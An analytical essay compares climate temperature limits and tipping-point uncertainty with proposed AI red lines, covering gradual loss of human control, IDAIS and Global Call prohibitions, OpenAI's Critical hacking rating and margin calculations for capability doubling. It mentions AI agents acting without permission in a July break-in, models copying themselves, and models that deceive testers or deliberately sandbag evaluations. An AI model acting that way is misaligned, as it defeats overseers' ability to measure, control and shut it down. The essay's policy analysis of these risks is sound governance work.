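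Slow adoption is more reassuring about a sudden takeover than about a gradual loss of influence, which doesn't need to be fast. Its benefit depends on whether institutions use the extra time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difficulties. Their guide mentions that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An institution that slow to change may take a long time to become dependent on AI and just as long to correct a mistake.

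*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, returns to this. It argues that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting which models companies can release. It also admits that "we are not great at normal policymaking", and that the US government had yet to take concrete action even on measures with broad support, such as audits of AI companies. It acknowledges that its view is partly a recommendation.

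They have also become more guarded about AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that their reasoning would hold even for such AI. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still thought that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he made the case for normality again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). METR later estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which makes the self-improvement exception harder to ignore, though it isn't evidence of a discontinuity.

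Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedbacks that make matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas real people organize against a technology, sometimes before it arrives, and can slow, redirect or reverse its spread. This is a good point, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might fail to stop the process. Resistance can mean giving up the benefits of AI, and a country that does so may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička also accepts that the conflict over AI could itself be very destructive.

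### Looking for signs of commitment

One sign that people were committed to losing control might be a dependence on AI that was too disruptive to undo. Suppose a tax office replaces its staff with AI, the former staff retire, and nobody trains successors. The office could still switch the AI off, but then it couldn't collect taxes. Another sign would be a government that no longer needed the cooperation of the people it governed.

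Much of this irreversibility would be passive, because lost skills are slow to rebuild. Some would be adversarial, because companies and officials would defend an arrangement that benefits them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that people would have to manage much of the risk once AI is in use, by controlling how it enters society and making sure people's needs are met. The companies and officials defending the arrangement would be gaining strength at the same time.

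Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They list the thresholds as an open question.

The economic evidence from early 2026 showed little sign of commitment. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) relied on figures that Kapoor and Narayanan summarize: average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. The economy evidently still needed people. But in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages do not rule out commitment. National averages can also hide a fall in hiring in particular occupations.

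The way people use AI is similarly hard to interpret. Lee Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026) called this use so normal that it was boring. That counts against an abrupt transformation, but a gradual increase in dependence might also look boring.

Politics gives more cause for concern. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. According to Stuart Russell, quoted by Gardels, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. This resembles Kokotajlo's example of an economy that won't slow down. However, Sinha says that safety concerns took over public discussion of AI that month, and that this has happened at least once a year since 2023. People can clearly still object,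 but they have had trouble turning their objections into limits.

There is less evidence for Kokotajlo's example of ruined public judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If so, the example is unlikely in its extreme form. But they acknowledge that the spread of AI companions and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. People who watch only for political propaganda might miss the influence of chatbots that users treat as friends.

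### Whether the loss has a date

Zack Davis, who reviewed Kokotajlo's post, objected that a point of no return depends on the means available to intervene as well as on the state of the world, and used the example of a falling ball. A net that can stop the ball only at speeds of up to 20 metres a second has to catch it within about two seconds of its release, while a net that can cope with twice that speed has about four seconds.

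Davis also doubted that the decline of human influence would have any identifiable turning point. A pessimist could say that people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside all his other work to focus on the problem. Davis thought this continuous loss was the underlying reality, and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought.

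Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He had already acknowledged in the post that people might lose influence over years, and he offered to label the single date a simplification if he revised the post. He also explained that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

The date is therefore approximate and depends on how much loss counts as "most". A date can be more exact for a particular action, because even a smooth decline eventually makes that action impossible.

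### How much time the lag gives

Suppose that people's capacity to act is 100 units and falls by 10 per cent a year, while the effort needed to undo their dependence on AI starts at 20 units and rises by 10 per cent a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate a case in which people become less able to undo their dependence as doing so gets harder.

| Year | Capacity to act | Effort needed | Share of capacity needed |
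|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 4 | 66 | 29 | 45% |
| 8 | 43 | 43 | 100% |
| 12 | 28 | 63 | 222% |

The point of no return comes after about eight years, when people still have 43 per cent of their capacity and probably don't feel powerless. Their capacity takes almost 22 years to fall to a tenth of its original level, and nearly two-thirds of that time comes after the point of no return. A measure that took half the effort would remain possible for about eleven and a half years.

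If capacity stayed at 100, the deadline would be about 17 years away, so losing the ability to act cuts the available time roughly in half. This loss of capacity is the main difference from an ice sheet. A country that puts off building a sea wall may be richer and have better technology when it starts, but if it puts off reducing its dependence on AI, it may have fewer people who know how to do without it.

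The decline need not be so steady. An election or a scandal could restore some of the lost capacity, as Jedlička's argument suggests, and a crisis could destroy more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, which might help people keep up but would make them more dependent on AI.

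Stopgaps could still be valuable if they preserve the ability to act. A hospital or tax office could keep enough trained staff to run without AI and have them practise regularly. This would cost money and might seem wasteful for years. But in the example, just keeping capacity from shrinking would give people about nine more years to decide what to do.

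## Temperature limits in climate policy

People who expect to lose the ability to act can agree on a limit while they are still able to keep to it. Governments have tried this with global warming for about three decades. They first chose a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and later added one of 1.5 °C. Long-term warming is now probably just below 1.5 °C. Scientists still disagree about whether either limit marks a physical threshold, and experiments suggest that whether a limit marks one affects how well a group keeps to it.

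### The tolerable window

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the treaty doesn't define "dangerous". When the treaty's members first met, in Berlin in 1995, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) offered a definition in *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995). The council first decided which range of climates people could tolerate, which it called a "tolerance window", and then calculated which emissions would keep the world inside it. Most studies at the time started from emissions and calculated the consequences.

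WBGU based the upper limit of its temperature window on geological history. In the period that shaped today's ecosystems, the Earth's average temperature ranged from 10.4 °C in the last ice age to 16.1 °C in the last warm period. WBGU widened this range by half a degree at each end, to 9.9 °C and 16.6 °C. The pre-industrial average was 14.6 °C, so the upper limit allowed 2 °C of warming, of which about 0.7 °C had already happened.

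The council added the extra half degree to a limit that would otherwise have been 1.5 °C, because it didn't want to overstate the cuts that governments would have to make. This put the limit slightly above the warmest climate that present ecosystems had survived, so it was not a guardrail in the sense of a limit set deliberately short of a suspected threshold.

The council also limited the rate of warming, because it judged that 0.2 °C per decade might cost about 5 per cent of world output once droughts and storms were included, and that societies could not bear a greater loss. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues (1999) compare this with the 4 to 5 per cent of output that West Germany transferred to the East each year in the early 1990s, which they say stretched the country's finances to the limit.

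They assume that damage grows with the square of the speed of warming, and that societies adapt less easily near the upper edge. Over the last degree of the window, this gives

fastest tolerable warming = 0.2 × √(2 − W)

where W is the warming so far in °C and the answer is in °C per decade. At 1 °C of warming the limit is 0.2 °C per decade, at 1.75 °C it is 0.1, and at 2 °C it is zero. A world below 2 °C could therefore still be outside the window because it was warming too fast.

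The same method works with a physical threshold instead of a judgement about cost. Zickfeld and Bruckner, in *Reducing the Risk of Abrupt Climate Change*, used it to calculate which emissions would preserve the Atlantic overturning circulation.

### From Berlin to Paris

The council described its window as a thought experiment. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber helped start the political process that took the 2 °C limit from the German government to the European Union and then to the UN, according to Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann's *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016). The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognized "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. A year later, in Cancún, governments adopted the limit and agreed to consider tightening it to 1.5 °C, which small island states had championed. After a review involving more than 70 experts, 195 nations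 agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

Climate policy did not keep a limit on the rate of warming. PIK's *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development* suggests that a single temperature scale helped the talks because every delegation could say which number it wanted, and that this would have been hard to imagine with a measure such as the rate of warming. But a temperature limit alone does not account for that rate. In simulations by van Westen and colleagues, whether the Atlantic circulation collapsed at 2 °C depended on how quickly the world reached that temperature.

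The lower limit also looked difficult to meet from the start. *Science and policy characteristics of the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (2016) notes that most low-emission scenarios then available exceeded 1.5 °C at least temporarily before 2100.

### How a limit becomes a budget

Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for a very long time, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated one with a simple model. In the long run, 2 °C of warming corresponds to 429 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, 139 more than before industrialization. The ocean eventually absorbs about 85 per cent of what people emit, so each billion tonnes of carbon adds only about 0.07 parts per million in the long run. An increase of 139 parts per million therefore allows total emissions of about 1,975 billion tonnes. People had emitted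 426 billion by 1995, which left about 1,550 billion.

However people spread emissions over time, emissions have to be zero once the budget is used up. WBGU concluded in 1995 that the world could continue with business as usual for about 25 years, but would then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years. It recommended cutting them by about 1 per cent a year for more than 150 years, starting almost immediately.

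Modern budgets are much smaller than the 1999 figure, which is equivalent to about 5,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of the gas). Schellnhuber and colleagues give 1,000 billion tonnes from 2011 onwards for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, and 400 billion for 1.5 °C. Much of the difference arises because the older budget covers many centuries, during which the ocean keeps absorbing carbon. Only about 2,100 billion tonnes of that budget was available before 2100. The older calculation also left out other greenhouse gases.

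The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, it would have used up the 400 billion by about 2021 and would use up the 1,000 billion by about 2036. Later estimates of the 1.5 °C budget were somewhat larger, which delays the first date by a few years. The concentration of carbon dioxide reached 426.8 parts per million in 2025, up 2.8 in a year, according to the Chinese news report *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破* (Pan, 2026). It is about to pass the 429 that Petschel-Held and colleagues allowed in the long run. Their model allowed a temporary peak of 460, because temperature lags behind concentration, but the concentration would reach that level in the late 2030s at the present pace.

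### Guardrails or benchmarks

Schellnhuber and colleagues defend the Paris limits as protection against tipping. They plot the main tipping elements on a temperature scale, with bars showing the range in which each threshold may lie. They expect the Earth system as a whole to stay largely intact between 1.5 and 2 °C, though some elements may tip. Warming of 3 to 5 °C would seriously damage most of the elements. They concede that 2 °C is "not a safe bet", and think governments were wise to aim lower. They cite an estimate that 2 °C of warming could raise sea level by 2 to 3 metres by 2300, with the sea still rising then, while in a 1.5 °C scenario the rise might peak at about 1.5 metres.

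Kopp and colleagues argued in 2025 that temperature limits such as 1.5 °C are policy benchmarks with no special physical meaning. If scientists knew that the ice sheets and reefs would be lost at exactly 1.50 °C, they write, it might be worth an enormous effort to stop at 1.49 °C, perhaps even by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. But despite the "1.5°C" in its title, the paper by Armstrong McKay and colleagues shows only that the world may already have passed some thresholds and is more likely to pass others as it warms.

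Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which participants in the UN climate talks commonly confused the agreed temperature limits with tipping points. They worry that this confusion could lead people to demand reckless emergency measures just before the world reaches a limit, and to give up just after. They still think precise targets are useful as milestones.

Kopp and colleagues have the better case on the physical question. Petschel-Held and colleagues had already acknowledged in 1999 that the choice of window could not be purely scientific. They wrote that, in standard economic terms, a fixed limit makes sense only if damage rises extremely steeply just beyond it, and that nobody could yet say reliably where such a boundary lay.

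Whether a 2 °C limit is adequate also depends on what it is supposed to protect. The limit is well below the central estimate of the Atlantic circulation's threshold, though the circulation might fail at less warming than that estimate. It is above the central estimates for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and for coral reefs, so a world that settled at 2 °C would probably lose all three despite roughly meeting its commitment.

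### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Mistaking a policy limit for a natural threshold may have been useful if people keep to a limit more readily when they believe that nature set it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, suggest that this is why negotiators wanted the number to come from science. Their experiment tested how people behave when they know where a dangerous threshold lies and when they don't.

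In one experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game in groups of ten without being told that it was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Each chip contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. Then they all contributed at the same time.

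Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and the other nine players contribute 15 each. The tenth player can complete the total with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 and pay back €0.75. Contributing this fair share is also in the player's own interest, because it costs a net €5.25 and avoids a loss of €15.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cheap chips alone can bring the group only to 100, where it is still certain to lose. Each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, for a total return of €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone wants the chips bought but would rather someone else bought them.

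The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, nine groups had no chance of avoiding the loss and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. On average, these groups proposed 166 chips and pledged about 158, but contributed only 77.

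Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible thresholds span w chips, leaving one chip out raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Buying it is therefore worthwhile if

15/w ≥ 0.95

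which means that w can be at most about 15.8. They compared five ranges, with ten groups for each. (The results for the narrowest and widest match those of 2012 exactly, so these are probably the same groups.)

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
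| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

As predicted, cooperation broke down when the width of the uncertainty range increased from 10 to 20. Real thresholds are proportionally much more uncertain. Greenland's threshold could lie anywhere from 0.8 to 3 °C, a range wider than the central estimate. On this evidence, climate science would have to narrow the range enormously before it changed how governments behaved.

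The comparison is not quite fair, because the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the players would have reason to cooperate across a range of almost 158 chips, wide enough to cover every case in the table. Nobody has worked out the equivalent figure for countries and the climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg say this needs more research.

States may find cooperation easier than the students did because they negotiate for decades, watch one another's emissions, and can punish a country that breaks its word, whereas the students had one round and no sanctions. But the students were equals, and they faced the consequences of failure within minutes. When a government allows an ice sheet to become committed to melting, most of the harm falls on people who aren't born yet, which should make cooperation harder.

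The experiments show that people who want to avoid a disaster, understand the rules and can afford to act may still fail because they don't know where the danger begins. They can't show that climate talks must fail. Governments have similarly pledged less than their common goal requires, although the cost of giving up fossil fuels might explain that just as well. An uncertain threshold can still help. In related experiments, groups facing one contributed more than groups with no threshold, and did better when some members offered early on to pay their share.

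Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so each country gained by joining as long as the others did. Such a penalty works even if nobody knows where the threshold is, because governments decide when the penalty applies.

### Passing 1.5 °C

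November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average, the first month above 2 °C in data going back to 1940. It beat the previous record by more than a quarter of a degree, as Hausfather (2026) reports in *The first month above 2C*. This did not breach the Paris limit, although the headline of The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) makes it sound as if it did. The Paris goal refers to long-term averages without natural variability, as Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare explain in *Getting it right matters*. A record El Niño was adding to the heat that month.

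The longer averages of warming are close to 1.5 °C. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the first nine months of 2026 at about 1.47 °C. The organization's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, listed in Jeong's *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'* (2026), are 1.46, 1.55 and 1.43 °C, which average 1.48 °C. Each could be off by 0.13 °C, so people will disagree about the year in which long-term warming passes 1.5 °C. Pan reports that the European Union's climate service gives more than a 99 per cent chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C, as 2024 did.

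With the world close to exceeding the 1.5 °C limit, scientists and UN officials have begun to treat it as a temperature to return to. The UN Environment Programme said in September that the world would probably exceed it within a few years, and called for measures to keep the overshoot small and short. That advice fits the finding by Ritchie and colleagues that the length of an overshoot matters as well as its height. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Joeri Rogelj argued that 1.5 °C is a political limit informed by science, and that governments' duties under the Paris Agreement don't lapse when the world crosses it.

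Governments have not cut emissions nearly fast enough for either purpose. Rogelj estimated a one-in-eight chance of staying below 1.5 °C even if governments met all their pledges.

Kopp and colleagues also think that people who believe 1.5 °C is a tipping point may trust the next warning less if the world passes it and they see nothing tip. Reefs might quickly provide visible evidence of tipping, but an ice sheet that became committed to melting this year would look much the same for decades.

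## AI red lines

Climate negotiators agree on what to measure, whereas most of the proposed limits for AI are red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses that people declare off limits in advance. Scientists from several countries proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. In September 2025, a campaign backed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments are about to miss that deadline. Meanwhile, OpenAI has built two models that reach the highest danger level for hacking in its own safety rules, and at least one of them is available to the public.

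### What the proposals forbid

The Beijing proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions, and a tester would still have to resolve at least one question about each.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a tester would have to settle |
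|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or build a system at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | How closely people must check what they approve |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | How much help is substantial, and compared with what |
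| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How to detect a deception that works |

The first red line still allows AI companies to use AI to help build its successors, as they already do, as long as people approve and take part. It might even allow an intelligence explosion if staff signed off on every step. The other four lines depend on the deception line, because nobody could trust a test result from a system that can reliably fool its testers.

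The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross a line. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules, a condition similar to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

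The later campaign is broader and less specific. CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) had more than 200 prominent signatories when it began on 22 September 2025, according to the OECD, and now has more than 300. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, Stuart Russell and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any particular one, which probably helped it win such varied support.

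Some of the examples concern how people use AI. They would ban weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, AI that pretends to be human, and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Other examples concern what AI systems can do, such as replicate without authorization or help people develop weapons of mass destruction. One would prohibit any system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. Taken literally, this might forbid publishing the weights of any powerful model, since nobody can switch off every copy. The Chinese company Z.ai signed the Call even though it publishes the weights of its GLM models.

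Bans on uses are easier to define than bans on capabilities. Whether an AI system has the authority to launch a missile, for example, is a yes-or-no question that doesn't depend on how capable the system is. But such bans do little about a system that acts without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The organizers say that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, came up independently at every workshop they held. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of one such meeting, has a slightly different list that adds critical infrastructure and human rights. Agreement on the areas is a start, but it's much harder to agree on where each line should be.

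### What became of the deadline

The campaign asked for an agreement to be operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organizers also described a more modest result, in which the UN General Assembly could welcome a list of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries could start talks on a treaty.

By early December, governments had not agreed on a list of AI red lines. The closest they had come was in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

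The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list included the United States, China, Google or Meta.

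The signatories promised to have ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That would help with an incident like the one in July, but it doesn't cover a model whose weights are public or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. They also agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models and to share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm. They set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint is fair, but common evaluation methods would be useful groundwork, because governments can't enforce a limit on something they measure in different ways.

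Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks "within the next year". Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) describes international regulation as a distant prospect and notes that Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for advanced AI and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework that took the full year would be ready in November 2027. Kokotajlo's group expects superhuman AI researchers to arrive during 2027 unless people slow progress, so the framework might come too late to influence how companies develop them.

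The United States and China have made some progress on military uses of AI. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they want humans involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he also described the agreement as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first description would rule out an AI system that chose its own targets in the middle of a battle, but the second might not.

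In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It would also be hard to check, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike. It is still the closest the United States and China have come to a new red line since November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

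At home, the US government has relied on promises. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes a September accord that is "morally binding" but not legally binding. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, which may be the only end-of-2026 deadline for AI safety that anyone meets.

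### OpenAI reaches its own limit

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers also promised to set their own limits by defining levels of risk they would consider intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That condition makes a company threshold weaker than a red line, because a company whose model reaches the threshold has to add safeguards but may carry on once it considers them good enough.

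The top capability level in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". A model reaches this level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At the level below, "High", OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. The Global Call cites this rule as an early example of a red line in practice.

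OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AISI published test results that support the rating. Both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave them some extra access.

GPT-6.2 Astra is on the market despite the rating. This doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rule, because the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether they are adequate, and it loses revenue if it decides they aren't. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

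Safeguards on the public version of a model also protect mainly against its users. The July break-in began inside OpenAI's own tests, so stricter rules for customers would not have prevented it. This is a good reason to apply the Critical standard during development, and a reason to have someone outside the company check it.

Both models have probably crossed the Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks, which forbids AI systems from being able to carry out seriously harmful attacks, even if nobody uses that ability. No government had adopted that line, so crossing it had no consequences.

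### How far ahead a line has to be

A red line works only if people can measure how close a system is to it and somebody has the power to stop. The line also has to be far enough from the danger that they can stop in time. That distance depends on how fast the danger is approaching and how long the response takes.

For a steady trend, the margin is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. If the planet warms by 0.25 °C a decade and the response takes 30 years, then

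0.25 °C per decade × 3 decades = 0.75 °C

To stay below 1.5 °C, people would have to start responding at 0.75 °C, a level the world had nearly reached by 1995. To stay below 2 °C, they would have to start at 1.25 °C, which the world has already passed. This margin of 0.75 °C assumes that warming continues at its full rate for all 30 years. If warming slowed steadily to zero over that time, half the margin would be enough.

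AI capability has tended to grow by doubling, so the margin is a ratio. If C is the dangerous level, τ the reaction time and D the doubling time, the line has to be at or below

C / 2^(τ/D)

If AI capability doubles every four months and a response takes 12 months to take effect, capability will double three times in the meantime. The red line therefore has to be at one eighth of the dangerous level. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete, on its own, a hacking project that would take an expert 80 hours. People would have to start responding when it can complete a ten-hour project, which might not seem very alarming.

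Four months seems a reasonable estimate of the current doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete, but it is uncertain. METR found in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the most recent data. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast as in the past, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to the seven-month trend, this speed-up implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months, with a range of 2.3 to 5.4. This is only a rough check, because a speed-up at one company may not carry over directly to the length of tasks AI can do.

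| Doubling time | Basis | Line for a 12-month response | Line for a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend since 2019 | About 1/3 | About 1/11 |
| 5.4 months | 1.3 times as fast | About 1/5 | About 1/22 |
| 4 months | Recent data in 2025 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 3.5 months | Twice as fast | About 1/11 | About 1/116 |
| 2.3 months | Three times as fast | About 1/35 | About 1/1,200 |

A slow response matters much more for AI than for the climate. Doubling the response time doubles the climate margin from 0.75 to 1.5 °C, but it moves the AI red line from 1/8 to 1/64 of the dangerous level. In the hacking example, a line at 1/64 would be a 75-minute project, which current models passed long ago.

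This is also the best argument for agreeing on a line early. Suppose governments spend eight of the 12 months deciding what to do and only four doing it. If they decide in advance, the response takes four months and the line can be at half the dangerous level. Companies could then use AI four times as capable before anyone had to stop them. Even a government that dislikes restrictions on AI therefore has a reason to decide early.

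The tests also have to be frequent and detailed enough. If a developer tests its models every four months, a model could cross the line just after one test and double in capability before the next, so the line would have to be at 1/16 instead of 1/8. A test that models either pass or fail is even less useful. On AISI's hardest network, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and then both Astra models succeeded every time. A red line set at success on that network would have been crossed without warning. Counting how many steps of an attack a model completes gives developers a better chance of noticing that a model is close to the line.

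Using red lines relies on somebody being able to shut a model down. OpenAI could do this with its own models within days, but nobody can once the weights are public. A red line for open models therefore has to come before release.

### Objections

Nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous, and uncertainty about a threshold ended cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Their remedy, a penalty that doesn't depend on where the threshold is, could also work for AI.

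AI could cross even a wide range of uncertainty about the dangerous level quickly. If that level were uncertain by a factor of ten, AI that doubled every four months would cross the range in about 13 months, whereas warming of 0.25 °C a decade would take 88 years to cross the estimated range for Greenland's threshold. Someone who assumed the highest level when the lowest was correct would lose more than the whole 12-month margin, so it is safer to measure the margin from the low end. This would bring the stop forward by at most 13 months, but the stop might then last for years, and people would go without the benefits of better AI throughout. How much people would lose from a cautious line therefore depends mainly on what would allow development to resume. The Beijing scientists would require developers to prove their systems safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a very capable system.

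Tests can also miss abilities. A model may do much better once somebody connects it to good tools, and a hostile model might deliberately do badly. A wider margin helps with the first problem. If tests reveal only half of what a model can do, the line has to move from 1/8 to 1/16. No fixed margin is enough if a model deliberately hides its abilities, which is why the red line on deception matters so much and is so hard to enforce.

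Regulators could avoid some of this by limiting computing power, which they can measure before a model exists. The Beijing scientists' register of large training runs is a step toward this. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, capability would still double every eight months and use up an eightfold margin in two years. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, and companies would probably oppose every reduction.

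The most common objection is that rivals won't stop, which is Bessent's reason for rejecting a pause. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. For example, China's main AI standards body has written that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that whether this could escape human control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has an interest in finding such signals. The signals are also only statements, though American officials who say that China will never agree have done little to test that claim.

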